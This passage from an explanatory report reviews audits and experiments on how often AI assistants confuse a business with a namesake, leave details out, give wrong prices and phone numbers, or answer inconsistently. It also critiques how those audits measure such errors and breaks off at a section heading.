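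The remaining 4% is five or six brands, and it includes vague, outdated and wrong descriptions as well as failures to recognise the brand. Victorious doesn't separate out the descriptions of a different company. It appears to have avoided one conflict of interest, since its *Quarterly Search Report* (2026) for the third quarter states that none of the brands in the group are current or former clients. The report also discloses that Claude and Meta AI answered without searching the web. If Victorious collected its earlier answers the same way, Meta AI's poor result with software brands may reflect the limits of its stored knowledge more than the limits of the product as people use it.

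Victorious counted a description as accurate if it explained what the company sells and which markets it serves. An assistant can sometimes infer this from the company's name, as it can with LLM Listed's question about core purpose. *Brand Recall and Category Accuracy in Language Models* (2026) tested Google's Gemma family of models, without web access, on 1,000 business software brands. It found that naming a brand and placing it in the right category occurred at different rates and were associated with different characteristics of the brand, which is a reason not to treat recognition as one ability. A model could also give the right category but have the wrong company in mind, because two plumbing firms can both be called Northgate.

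Some audits remove the difficult cases before counting. PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* describes how Empirank produced the figures that Relevant Audience also reported, including that 1.9% of claims were incorrect. Empirank dropped nine recommendations because it couldn't safely establish which business each one referred to, then checked claims about the remaining 182 businesses. This is a sensible way to measure false claims, but the 1.9% leaves out the answers most likely to involve a confused identity. If the nine recommendations were for nine different businesses, they made up 4.7% of the original 191, which is close to LLM Listed's 5%, though they were unresolved cases rather than confirmed confusions.

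### Crediting a company's products to a rival

An assistant can describe a company correctly and still attribute its products to another. AIMCLEAR's *Study Finds AI System Crediting Brand Trademarks to Rival Companies* reports an audit that the marketing agency carried out for one anonymous client in May 2026. The agency asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar about the client's products by name, and also examined Google's AI Overviews.

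In AIMCLEAR's tests, Claude associated four of the client's trademarks with four other companies. In three cases it named the other company as the maker, and in the fourth it hedged between the client and a competitor. AIMCLEAR saw the error in all three test runs over a week and puts the rate at 8.2% of answers to questions that named a product, which would be about six of Claude's 76 answers in the last run. Gemini made no such error in 78 answers, and Sonar made none in 77.

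Suppose Northgate Plumbing sells an annual boiler check called WarmPipe. A customer asks an assistant about WarmPipe, and it describes the service accurately but attributes it to Ridings Heating, a competitor. The same assistant might correctly answer "What does Northgate Plumbing do?" It has matched a product to the wrong maker rather than mistaken one firm for the other. This is closer to a merged answer than to identity confusion, because it attaches a fact about one company to another.

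The consequences differ too. A customer who gets a confused description of Northgate already knew the firm's name and may notice that something is wrong. The customer who asked about WarmPipe may call Ridings Heating without ever learning that Northgate exists.

An audit that asks only about companies by name would miss this. In Search Engine Journal, Forrester calls such questions the least informative test, because the name helps the assistant find whatever little material exists about the company. He recommends also asking about capabilities and categories without naming the company, so that the assistant has to supply the name. AIMCLEAR did this by asking about products, and found an error that a question about the client might not have exposed.

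AIMCLEAR argues that the error came from Claude's model and not from the web, since none of the 1,231 reseller pages it checked credited a trademark to the wrong company. The correct answers from Gemini and Sonar support this. But the reseller pages are only part of the web. A competitor's comparison page that mentioned both companies, for example, could have caused the error. The audit also doesn't report whether Claude could search when it answered.

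The 8.2% is also weak evidence about companies in general, because it comes from one assistant's answers about one brand, which was a paying client. Another AIMCLEAR result shows how much such rates can vary. In the first round, GPT-4o treated the client's products as generic and left out the brand in 74.2% of answers. In a later round with a narrower set of questions, the figure was 6.8%.

### Do small and local businesses fare worse?

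LLM Listed's claim that assistants misunderstand local businesses four times as often as national brands is hard to check, because most audits cover only one kind of business. The best available comparison is a London audit by Searchable, a firm that sells AI visibility software, which sorts businesses by size instead of location. IT Brief UK took its figures from this audit. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Searchable collected 13,365 answers from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini about 165 businesses, and checked the answers against LinkedIn profiles and Companies House records.

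In the audit, the rate of name confusion was 4% for small and medium-sized firms and 0.7% for large companies. The rate for the smaller firms was nearly six times as high, compared with four times in LLM Listed.

The number of answers makes this result look more precise than it is. Searchable collected 81 answers per business, and an assistant that confuses a firm once will probably do so again. Lagonsin doesn't say how many of the 165 businesses were large, but if 65 were, 0.7% of the answers about them would be about 37 answers. A single company with an awkward name could account for all of them. If one did, the audit would have found no confusion among large companies without it, and a second company like it would have cut the ratio to about three. The difference between small and large firms is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

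A second audit by Searchable covered shops on British high streets. Retail Focus' *Nearly two-thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot inaccuracies* reports that the audit put more than 72,000 questions to the same three assistants and included the town or city in the prompts. Even with the location, the assistants attached the wrong brand to a shop's name in 2.5% of answers. About one in 15 of the websites they gave was a dead link, a lookalike or the site of a different business.

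The assistants in this audit gave the wrong postcode about one time in ten, but only 15% of the wrong locations were 20 miles or more from the shop. A namesake in another part of the country would usually be that far away. Most of the closer errors probably involved an old address, another branch or a neighbouring shop.

Searchable has also asked employees of 1,704 brands to grade facts that AI products stated about their employers. *The AI brand misinformation report* finds that 9.4% of the facts about firms with up to 50 staff were false, compared with 6.3% for firms with more than 250. These figures combine mistaken identity, outdated facts and inventions, with no separate rate for each. The rate for the smaller firms is only about one and a half times the rate for the larger ones, so a firm's size may matter more for identity than for facts in general. But the two studies differ in so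 many ways that this could be a coincidence.

The other audits support the same conclusion less directly. Insites found that ChatGPT and Perplexity matched local businesses' Google profiles about half the time, while SOCi found them about 68% accurate for brands with many locations, though the two firms may define accuracy differently. Insites also found that businesses recognised by both assistants averaged 133 Google reviews, while those recognised by neither averaged 11. This suggests that the amount of public information about a business matters, perhaps more than whether it is local. A popular restaurant with 2,000 reviews may be easier to identify than a national supplier of industrial valves.

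*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) asked five models for restaurant information across five US cities and could not match 31.1% of the restaurants the models named to real ones. Those restaurants apparently don't exist, so they shouldn't be counted as cases of confusing one business with another. The study also has no national chains for comparison.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that assistants confuse small firms more often than large ones. LLM Listed's estimate of four times as often is plausible, but no other audit has compared local businesses with national brands in the same way. Most of these figures come from firms that sell to small businesses or to the agencies that serve them, so those firms have a reason to emphasise the gap.

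### Is 5% high or low?

Whether LLM Listed's 5% is unusual depends mainly on whether it is a share of companies or of answers. If it is a share of companies, it is similar to what Insites and Searchable found. With four assistants each giving one relevant answer per company, it corresponds to between 1.25% and 5% of answers, and Searchable's 2.5% for high-street shops falls within that range. Insites tested two assistants, and between 1.7% and 2.7% of businesses had at least one answer in which no detail matched, depending on how often both assistants failed on the same business. Adding two more assistants could bring that close to 5%.

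If LLM Listed's 5% is a share of answers, it is relatively high. It would exceed the 4% that Searchable found for small London firms, even though LLM Listed's sample also included national brands, which should have lowered the rate. The only higher figures are Insites' for wrong names, which may include harmless variations, and AIMCLEAR's for misattributed trademarks, which are a different kind of error.

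The audits count different things, so their results can't be compared more closely. A reasonable guess from the available figures is that assistants describe the wrong business in roughly 1% to 4% of answers about small firms, and less often for large ones. The rate could be much higher for a firm with a better-known namesake, but none of these audits reports that rate separately.

| Audit | What it counts as the wrong business | Rate | Share of what |
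|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Listed | The assistant "confused the company with a different business", with no further definition | 5% | Companies or answers |
| Insites, strict measure | No detail matches the Google profile | 1.68% for ChatGPT, 1.04% for Perplexity | Businesses the assistant found |
| Insites, loose measure | The name doesn't match the Google profile | 6.38% for ChatGPT, 5.18% for Perplexity | Businesses the assistant found |
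| London audit in Lagonsin | The assistant confuses or misattributes the firm's name | 4% for small and medium-sized firms, 0.7% for large ones | Probably answers |
| High-street audit in Retail Focus | The assistant attaches the wrong brand to a shop's name | 2.5% | Answers |
| WebMax Canada | The assistant fails to identify the intended business | None for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude; upper limit about 17% | 16 businesses |
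| Victorious | No separate count; a confused description would be one of several kinds of failure | Up to 4% for all failures together | Probably brands |
| Empirank's audit in PPC Land | Nothing; it removed businesses it could not identify | None given | Not applicable |
| AIMCLEAR | The assistant credits the client's trademark to another company | 8.2% for Claude, 0% for Gemini and Perplexity | Answers about one brand's products |

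## Audits of missing, wrong and inconsistent details

An AI assistant that identifies the right company can still omit part of what the company sells, quote last year's price or give a different answer the next day. LLM Listed reported such problems far more often than identity confusion. It found omissions in 28% of responses and consistent recommendations for only 46% of companies. Other audits also found that missing details are common. Most of them put the rate of false statements below 10%, although it can look much higher for prices and phone numbers.

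### Seer Interactive's audit of its own brand

Seer Interactive, a Philadelphia digital marketing agency that sells AI visibility services, began checking AI assistants' answers about itself after several of them mentioned high turnover among its account managers. The agency traced the claim to one negative client review from 2018. It then listed 87 attributes of the company, including founding year, executives, and the services it does and doesn't offer. The agency's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* covers 28,123 answers to 1,562 prompts, collected from six AI products between 1 May and 9 June 2026, with an average of three answers per prompt from each product.

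The agency marked an answer as accurate if it got the attribute right, inaccurate if it was wrong or outdated, and a non-answer if the product declined to answer or told the user to check with the agency. Two of the products are part of Google's search engine. AI Overviews are summaries above the search results, and AI Mode works more like a chatbot.

| Product | Accurate | Inaccurate | Non-answer | Accurate when it answered |
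|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | 74.2% | 1.7% | 24.1% | 97.8% |
| AI Overviews | 66.3% | 5.7% | 28.0% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 1.3% | 27.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude | 52.6% | 1.1% | 46.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini | 67.5% | 4.3% | 28.2% | 94.1% |
| Perplexity | 67.5% | 3.3% | 29.2% | 95.3% |
| Average | 66.0% | 2.8% | 31.2% | 95.9% |

Claude's ranking depends on whether non-answers count. It gave 2,893 accurate answers, 59 inaccurate ones and 2,544 non-answers. Its accuracy was 52.6% across all 5,496 questions, the worst score of the six, but 98.0% across the 2,952 it answered, just behind ChatGPT. AI Overviews scored almost 14 points higher than Claude on the first measure and six points lower on the second, because they answered more questions but gave about five times as many inaccurate answers.

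Whether Claude or AI Overviews did better depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer. If a false answer does *w* times as much harm as a non-answer, the total harm per 100 questions is 46.3 + 1.1*w* for Claude and 28.0 + 5.7*w* for AI Overviews, so Claude does better when *w* is above about four. Claude is probably the better choice for a customer who would lose a day's work by ringing a closed office, but might not be for one who is only browsing. ChatGPT does better than Claude unless a false answer is nearly 100 times as harmful as a non-answer.

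The test setup may also partly explain Claude's reluctance. Seer noticed that Claude often relied on its training data instead of citing outside sources. In one non-answer that Seer quotes, Claude mentioned an August 2025 knowledge cutoff and recommended the agency's website. With a search tool, Claude might have checked that website itself.

The average error rate of 2.8% implies roughly 790 inaccurate answers, and about half of them concerned three subjects. More than a quarter (223) concerned a San Diego office that had closed, 109 listed services that the agency doesn't offer, such as reputation management, and 85 gave the wrong number of staff.

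The 28,123 answers describe one company in detail but give little idea of how assistants treat companies in general. Seer is also an easy case, because it has invested heavily in AI visibility and its own website supplied 35% of the citations in the answers. In Searchable's survey of 1,704 brands, employees judged between 6.3% and 9.4% of facts about their employers to be false, depending on the size of the firm. The error rate might be higher still for a small local business with little information about it online.

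### What counts as an omission

The 31.2% rate of non-answers depends mostly on which questions Seer chose to ask, so it is a limited measure of how much assistants leave out. The agency divided its prompts into three types. Direct prompts asked for a fact, such as where Seer has its headquarters, and 90.4% of the answers were accurate. Indirect prompts were more open, such as asking to hear about Seer's offices, and 88.7% of the answers were accurate. Comparative prompts asked how Seer compares with other agencies, or which agencies a customer might consider. Of those answers, 18.8% were accurate and 80.3% were non-answers.

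We calculate from these figures that comparative prompts produced about a third of all answers and around 85% of the non-answers. For the same company and the same six products, an audit would have reported a non-answer rate below 10% with only direct prompts and 80% with only comparative prompts.

Many of the comparative "non-answers" may not have been refusals. When Seer asked about digital marketing agencies headquartered in Philadelphia, the products gave a long list that didn't include Seer. The agency discusses this as a non-answer, although the products did answer the question. Leaving Seer out was an omission if it belonged on the list, but a reasonable choice if the list had room for only ten firms.

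To measure an omission rate, an auditor needs a list of what an answer should contain and a rule for which questions each item applies to. Northgate Plumbing's list might include boiler installation, boiler repairs and bathrooms. An answer to "What does Northgate do?" should mention all three, but an answer to "Where is Northgate?" doesn't need to. Without the rule, the auditor could count a correct address as an answer with three omissions.

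The share of answers that leave something out depends on the length of the list. Suppose an assistant mentions each item with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. With *m* items, the share of answers that leave out at least one is 1 − 0.9*ᵐ*. That is 27% for a list of three, close to LLM Listed's 28%. It rises to 65% for a list of ten, and with all 87 of Seer's attributes practically every answer would fail. An auditor could instead report the share of items left out, which would be 10% in every case. LLM Listed gives neither its lists nor their length, so its 28% could come from an assistant that rarely leaves out any given item or from one that often does.

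Seer avoided the problem by scoring one attribute at a time. A long answer that gives Philadelphia as the headquarters counts as accurate for that attribute, whatever else it leaves out. Under this rule, an answer that mentions Northgate's bathrooms but not its boilers would pass if the question was about bathrooms. LLM Listed would presumably record the same answer as an omission, since boilers are the firm's main business.

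What goes on the list also depends on who writes it. A company's marketing staff will want an answer to include the service they launched last month, while most customers would like to know whether the firm works in their area and roughly what it charges. It would be fairer to ask a sample of customers to rank the items before anyone collects the answers than to let the company or the auditor decide afterwards.

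Some omissions make the rest of the answer false. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on public information and reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Similarly, "Northgate charges no call-out fee" is misleading if the offer covers only Leeds and the customer lives in York. This kind of omission is easier to define than a missing service, because an auditor can ask whether a reader who acted on the answer would make a mistake.

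### Claims that an auditor cannot confirm

Empirank's August 2026 audit, which found 24 incorrect claims about 182 recommended businesses, ran into a different difficulty. For many of the claims, the auditor couldn't find evidence either way. PPC Land gives the full breakdown of the 1,257 testable claims that OpenAI's search-enabled model made about those businesses:

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
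| Confirmed correct | 749 | 59.6% |
| Unsupported: the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted it | 479 | 38.1% |
| Incorrect | 24 | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 0.4% |

The error rate could be from 1.9%, if all the unsupported claims were true, to 40%, if they were all false. Both extremes are unlikely. Among the 773 claims that Empirank could settle, 3.1% were incorrect. If the unsupported claims were false at the same rate, there would be about 15 more errors, and the overall rate would be about 3%. But the unsupported claims may well be false more often, since a model is more likely to generate false details when it has little information.

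Accreditations show why so many claims remained unresolved. Empirank confirmed only 5 of 26 claims (19.2%) about licences, memberships and similar credentials. It couldn't find evidence for most of the others, which doesn't mean they were false. If an assistant states that Northgate belongs to a trade association that doesn't publish its membership, an outside auditor can't tell whether the assistant is right, but Anna Cole, who owns the firm, could easily check. Audits like Seer's have this advantage because the company grades answers about itself, though it may be too strict about unflattering ones.

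Claims about identity were confirmed much more often, at 99.5% of 182. But Empirank had already removed nine recommendations whose identity was unclear, which makes that figure less reassuring. The audit also used AI agents for quality control, and they could make some of the same mistakes as the model. PPC Land reports that five of the 182 businesses (2.7%) had at least one error that Empirank considered highly severe. For a business owner, this figure may be more useful than the 11.0% with any error.

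### Phone numbers

A phone number seems much easier to check than an accreditation, but many companies have several. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a test of 178 questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" on seven AI products. The products gave a number in 91% of their answers. Seer then compared the numbers with three different reference records:

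| Reference record | Numbers that matched | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The page that the product cited | 93% | 7% |
| The company's customer service pages | 64% | 36% |
| The company's Google Business Profile | 27% | 73% |

The headline uses the middle row. The agency suggests that Google profiles did so badly because they often list a head office number, while the questions called for a customer service number. The hotel group IHG has one number in Google's AI Overview, another on a complaints site that some assistants cite, and several more on its own website, sorted by country. Seer acknowledges that all of these may reach IHG. Insites found wrong phone numbers for 30% to 39% of local businesses, but it checked them against Google profiles, so part of that rate probably also reflects the choice of reference record.

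The 93% figure suggests that the products were mostly copying phone numbers from real pages rather than inventing them. But a copied number can still be wrong if the page is wrong, and 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites. Some of these let users post information, so scammers could post their own numbers there. Such a number would pass the citation check because it appears on the cited page. Seer began the test after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supplied a scammer's number for Chase.

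Seer's headline average of 64% doesn't fit its accuracy scores for individual assistants, which range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. An average can't be below the lowest score, so the individual scores must be based on a different measure or a different set of answers. They are not a sound basis for choosing between the two assistants.

### Prices

Prices change often and vary by plan, country and contract length. AIBuilder Marketplace's *Do AI answers get software prices right?* (2026), the latest edition of its monthly check, found that 8 of 17 assessable ChatGPT answers on 1 December 2026 gave at least one price that was not on the vendor's pricing page. With so few answers, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 69%.

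Several limits the marketplace reports could produce false alarms. Its software reads each pricing page as it first loads, so it can miss prices behind a button that switches between monthly and annual billing. It also runs from a server in the European Union, where some vendors show prices in euros, while the ChatGPT answers came from a US setting. Other limits could hide mistakes. The check doesn't score claims that a plan is free or test whether the answer matched each price to the right plan, so ChatGPT could swap the prices of two plans and still pass.

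BeSeenByAI, another seller of AI visibility services, examined disagreements about prices by hand. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), the researchers took 136 websites that showed no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, all with web search, what each brand costs. The assistants stated a price in 78.5% of their answers, compared with 96.7% for a control group of 50 pages that did show one.

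A price that isn't on the company's site can still be correct, since a review site may have published it. The disagreements between assistants are more informative. The assistants gave different figures for 39.2% of the sites on which the researchers could compare them, or 38 sites, and the hand check sorted those as follows:

| Reason for the disagreement | Sites |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
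| Wrong price for the right company | 10 |
| Price of a different company with the same name | 6 |
| Effectively the same price | 4 |
| The researchers' own data error | 1 |

Fewer than half of the apparent errors were real. If the same were true of the eight answers that AIBuilder Marketplace flagged, only three or four would contain a wrong price, though the two tests differ too much to be sure.

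The test found six mistaken identities, although it wasn't designed to find them. If 38 sites are 39.2% of those compared, the researchers compared 97, and assistants confused at least 6.2% of these companies with a namesake. The 95% interval is about 3% to 13%, which is consistent with LLM Listed's 5% as a share of companies. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers checked only disagreements by hand and would have missed any case where all three assistants quoted the price of the same wrong company. On the other hand, an assistant can more easily end up on another firm's page when a company doesn't publish its prices, so 6.2% may be too high for companies in general.

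### The study behind "wrong 86% of the time"

In September 2026, *AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026) reported a much larger figure from a study by Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products. The 86% is the share of shopping questions that produced a repeatable factual conflict, meaning that answers contradicted each other on a checkable detail (The News International, *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?*, 2026). It is not an error rate, despite the title of Cawley's article.

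Product.ai put 220 questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. That makes 40 answers per question, and 8,794 in all after a few failures. If each answer had a 5% chance of containing a detail that clashed with the others, at least one of the 40 would clash on 87% of questions. Product.ai counted only repeatable conflicts, which should exclude some stray answers, so the share of answers with a clashing detail is probably higher than 5%, but it is certainly not 86%.

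A conflict also doesn't show which assistant, if any, is wrong. If one assistant gives a laptop's weight with its charger and another without, their answers conflict but both are right. Cawley quotes Product.ai as also counting "stale products presented as current", which is an error even if all the assistants agree. The category includes both contradictions and errors, but it misses any false price that every assistant repeats.

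Of the 913 prices that Product.ai could verify in the study, 85% matched the current listing and about 15% were wrong. The median error among the wrong prices was $300, on goods that included laptops, televisions and mattresses. Shop prices change faster than a company's address or list of services.

### Differences between assistants, between runs and over time

LLM Listed found that assistants gave consistent recommendations for 46% of companies. The inconsistency for the rest could have three sources: different assistants may give different answers, one assistant may answer the same question differently minutes later, and its answers may change over weeks as its developer updates the model or as web pages change. An auditor who asks each assistant only once can't tell these sources apart.

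Assistants often disagree about which business to recommend. Yext, which sells software for managing business listings, asked four of them for the top ten businesses of a given kind near a given neighbourhood. In 491,972 such comparisons, at least three of the four rarely put the same business first. The search marketing firm BrightEdge found disagreement about which brands to suggest in 61.9% of shopping queries, according to Storyboard18's *Online shoppers face confusion as ChatGPT and Google AI differ* (2025). But a question like who is the best plumber in Leeds has no single right answer, so disagreement is only a problem for customers who assume that an assistant's first choice is the obvious one.

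High agreement between assistants can be just as misleading. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Visibility for Local Business* reports SOCi's finding that ChatGPT recommended 1.2% of more than 350,000 business locations. If four assistants each recommended 1.2%, all four would leave out at least 95% of the locations. They would score as almost perfectly consistent on a measure that counted these shared omissions as agreement, even if they never recommended the same business.

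A single assistant's answers can also vary a lot. When Vikati and Ong (2025) asked ChatGPT for the best travel credit card with no annual fee, it recommended a Bank of America card. Hours later it answered the same question with a Chase card, and later still with one from Bilt. The second answer came from stored knowledge instead of a web search, so the recommendation may have changed partly because ChatGPT was drawing on different information. The example is from May 2025, and ChatGPT has changed since, but assistants' answers still vary between runs. In Product.ai's study, the free version of Gemini gave inconsistent answers to the same question 29% of the time, the highest rate of the services tested.

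Variation between runs can look like disagreement between assistants. If an auditor asked four identical assistants once each, and each recommended Northgate on 80% of runs, all four would recommend it with probability 0.8⁴, or 41.0%, and none would with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.2%. These identical assistants would therefore agree only about 41% of the time. LLM Listed's 46% could in principle arise in the same way. To detect a real difference, an auditor has to ask each assistant several times and check whether answers from different assistants disagree more often than repeated answers from the same assistant.

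Small chances of error also add up when one user asks repeatedly or many users ask once. If an assistant is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 86% chance of giving five correct answers in a row, though an audit that asked each question once would still report 97% accuracy.

The best evidence on change over time from outside the AI visibility industry comes from Full Fact. Its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, published in October 2026, the team graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against its own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek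 and Grok.

Full Fact scored the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. It counts answers as consistent if they stay materially the same over time and when the question is reworded. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* says the charity will publish the results in full, which the sellers rarely do with their audits.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims associated with the most sensitive topics. But some relied on old information without saying so, such as a figure or policy that was no longer in force. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, and in one of them a model abandoned a coherent answer. This is much less inconsistency than the shopping and recommendation studies found, probably because questions about public rules have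 settled answers and many official pages to support them. A question about Northgate's opening year also has a settled answer, but far fewer pages support it.

Asking a question daily for ten weeks gives about 70 answers from each chatbot. If a chatbot is wrong on one day in ten, 70 answers will almost certainly reveal the problem, while a single answer would miss it nine times out of ten. Daily questions still don't fully separate change over time from variation between runs. If each daily answer has an 80% chance of being right, a chatbot will go from wrong to right overnight about 11 times in ten weeks, even if neither the model nor the web changes. An auditor can recognise a lasting change because the later answers stay different, and would see it sooner by asking several times a day.

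AIBuilder Marketplace collects only one answer per tool per month, so it can't show whether a change for any particular tool comes from an update or from chance. If ChatGPT gives a wrong price in November and the right one in December, either could be the cause. The monthly total for all the tools is somewhat more informative, since luck partly evens out over 17 answers, but only a large change would stand out.

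### What one query per company can show

An auditor can reasonably estimate how often an assistant makes a particular mistake by picking, say, 250 companies at random and asking about each one once. The share of wrong answers is a fair estimate of that assistant's error rate per answer for that question on that day. Spreading a fixed number of queries over many companies usually gives a better estimate than asking about a few companies many times, because repeated answers about one company tend to contain the same errors. For example, Seer's 28,123 answers included 223 mentions of a former office.

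But one query per company can't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose an assistant confuses the company with another in 5% of its answers. It might always confuse the same 5% of companies, perhaps those with a famous namesake, or it might have a 5% chance of confusing any company on any run. The auditor has to repeat the queries to tell these cases apart. The table below compares them for 250 companies, using the seven runs per day that *Don't Measure Once* recommends.

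| Result | The same 5% of companies, every time | Any company, 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Confused companies after one query each | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13, on average |
| Companies confused at least once in seven queries | 12 or 13 | About 75 |
| Companies confused in all seven queries | 12 or 13 | None |

If the errors are concentrated in a few businesses, those few have a serious problem and most have nothing to worry about. If the errors are spread evenly, every business has a small problem, and nearly a third could get a false answer by asking seven times, then report it as evidence that the assistant can't identify them. The truth is probably somewhere in between. AIMCLEAR's test is closer to the first case, since Claude credited its client's trademarks to other companies in all three runs.

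For an individual company, one query shows very little. If ChatGPT describes Northgate correctly, Anna Cole knows that it can, but an assistant that gets the firm wrong 30% of the time would also pass a single check 70% of the time. It would pass seven in a row only 8% of the time. A single wrong answer proves only that the error can happen, so before paying anyone to fix it, she should ask several more times, each in a new conversation and in the words a customer would use.

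## Experiments on entities that share a name

An audit of live assistants can count confused answers, but it can rarely show whether an assistant found only the wrong firm's website, mixed up two firms' websites, or answered from stored knowledge. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers choose what the model reads and know the right answer in advance. Most experiments have used people and places from Wikipedia, which are far better documented than plumbing firms.

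### Reading pages about different entities

In 2024, Lee and colleagues built the AmbigDocs test from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. For each name, they split the articles into 100-word passages and looked for two passages about different entities that had four to nine consecutive words in common. Overlap in this range suggested that the passages covered similar subjects but weren't nearly identical. A language model then wrote a question that the two passages answered differently, and the researchers searched the other articles for more answers. The test has 36,098 questions about 102,624 entities, with an average of 2.92 correct answers per question. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found wrong answers in 4% and passages that discussed more than one of the namesakes in 2%.

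The researchers gave five models the questions and the relevant passages, and told them to answer from those passages alone. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, but two senators had that surname. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The table shows the five types of answer, with the results for GPT-4, the strongest model in the test. For the last column, the prompt also included two example questions with complete answers.

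| Type of answer | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930." | 38.9% | 58.6% |
| Partial | "Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838." | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Ambiguous | "Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838." | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Merged | "Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and again from 1929 to 1930." | 21.0% | 12.8% |
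| No answer | "The passages do not give his dates." | 3.1% | 1.2% |

Ambiguous and merged answers are the riskiest for customers. A partial answer names Felix Grundy, so a reader who meant Joseph can see the mistake, but an ambiguous answer doesn't make clear which entity it describes. "Northgate Plumbing sells pipes to the trade" is true of one Northgate, but it is an identity confusion for a customer who meant the other. GPT-4 gave an ambiguous or merged answer to 33% of the questions. The two examples cut this to about 16% without changing the model, so GPT-4 could often tell the entities apart but didn't do so unprompted. Developers could presumably get some of this benefit by instructing an assistant to name the entity in every answer.

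The models did worse with several passages than with one. Lee and colleagues scored answers higher for containing both the right fact and the words that distinguish the right entity. The five models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 out of 1 when given a single relevant passage, and between 0.23 and 0.47 when given passages about all the namesakes. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the second task required every answer instead of one. Adding other search results to the relevant passages lowered GPT-4's score further, from 0.47 to 0.36.

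The test showed that a model can be given all the right pages and still produce a merged answer. All five models did so on 19% to 23% of questions when the prompt contained no examples. These models date from 2023, and today's assistants are much more capable, so the percentages are out of date.

### True facts in a false biography

A merged answer can also pass a fact check. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) picked 500 names from Wikipedia, shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved five passages and asked a model to write one person's biography from them. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer and the death year that of an American football coach or player with the same name, so the biography matches neither man.

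FActScore, a common way to score such a text, splits it into short statements and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. The Hanley biography scores 100%, because each statement has an article that supports it. Chiang and Lee proposed a stricter score, D-FActScore. It groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who best fits the group, and checks each statement against that person's article only.

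Suppose an assistant gives five facts about Northgate Plumbing: it fits boilers, installs bathrooms, belongs to Anna Cole, sells pipes to the trade and has a warehouse in Darlington. The first three are true of the Leeds firm and the last two of the merchant. The answer scores 100% on FActScore and 60% on D-FActScore. An auditor who checks each claim against the web in general, or against the page cited for it, would also miss that the answer mixes two companies.

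Human annotators applied both scores to biographies from three of the five models. For the models that mixed people up, the stricter score was 8% to 16% lower. One biography gave the historian John Hemming the school and the degree of two other John Hemmings, and the score fell from 100% to 71%. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT did much better than the open models. Live assistants still make this kind of error. Forrester reports a September 2026 German ruling about a Google AI Mode answer that consisted of true facts about a different man.

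### Finding the right company's documents

AmbigDocs gave the models the right pages, but a live assistant has to find them first, and the search can fail even when the question names the company. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) tested three ways of answering questions from 167,050 documents that 10,511 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. All three used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

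The simplest system used similarity search, which turns passages into lists of numbers and fetches those closest in meaning to the question. Amin asked it which manufacturing and supply-chain risks the drug maker Moderna had disclosed. The top eight passages came from other companies, including NVIDIA and Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals. All eight discussed supply-chain risks, and because a passage's meaning depends mostly on its subject, the name "Moderna" in the question didn't outweigh that match. The system had passed the same question when the collection held one month of filings, but a larger collection contains more passages about similar subjects from other companies.

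The second system wrote database queries and produced all six answers that Amin classified as falsehoods. Each confused people who share a surname. When asked about the companies where Monica Lozano was an officer or director, it included Mondelez and Ternium, which are linked to Mariano and Santiago Lozano, because its query matched on the name. The third system first matched the person to a unique number that the regulator assigns, then used that number to look up companies and documents. It made no such error in 60 attempts.

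This is good evidence that a unique identifier prevents mix-ups between namesakes, but weaker evidence that such mix-ups are the main cause of false answers. Amin chose people who shared surnames with others in the collection, and the scoring looked for the specific wrong companies that a search by name would return. Other errors could be scored as failures but not as falsehoods, as happened when the third system reported 2,415 subsidiaries incorporated in Delaware and the collection contained 62,504. The study also used only 20 questions, all written by the designer of the third system.

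A UK company number could serve the same purpose for Northgate Plumbing. An assistant that looked up the number first could discard pages about other Northgates if those pages showed a company number. Directory entries and customer reviews usually don't, and sole traders don't have one.

### Whether models keep namesakes apart

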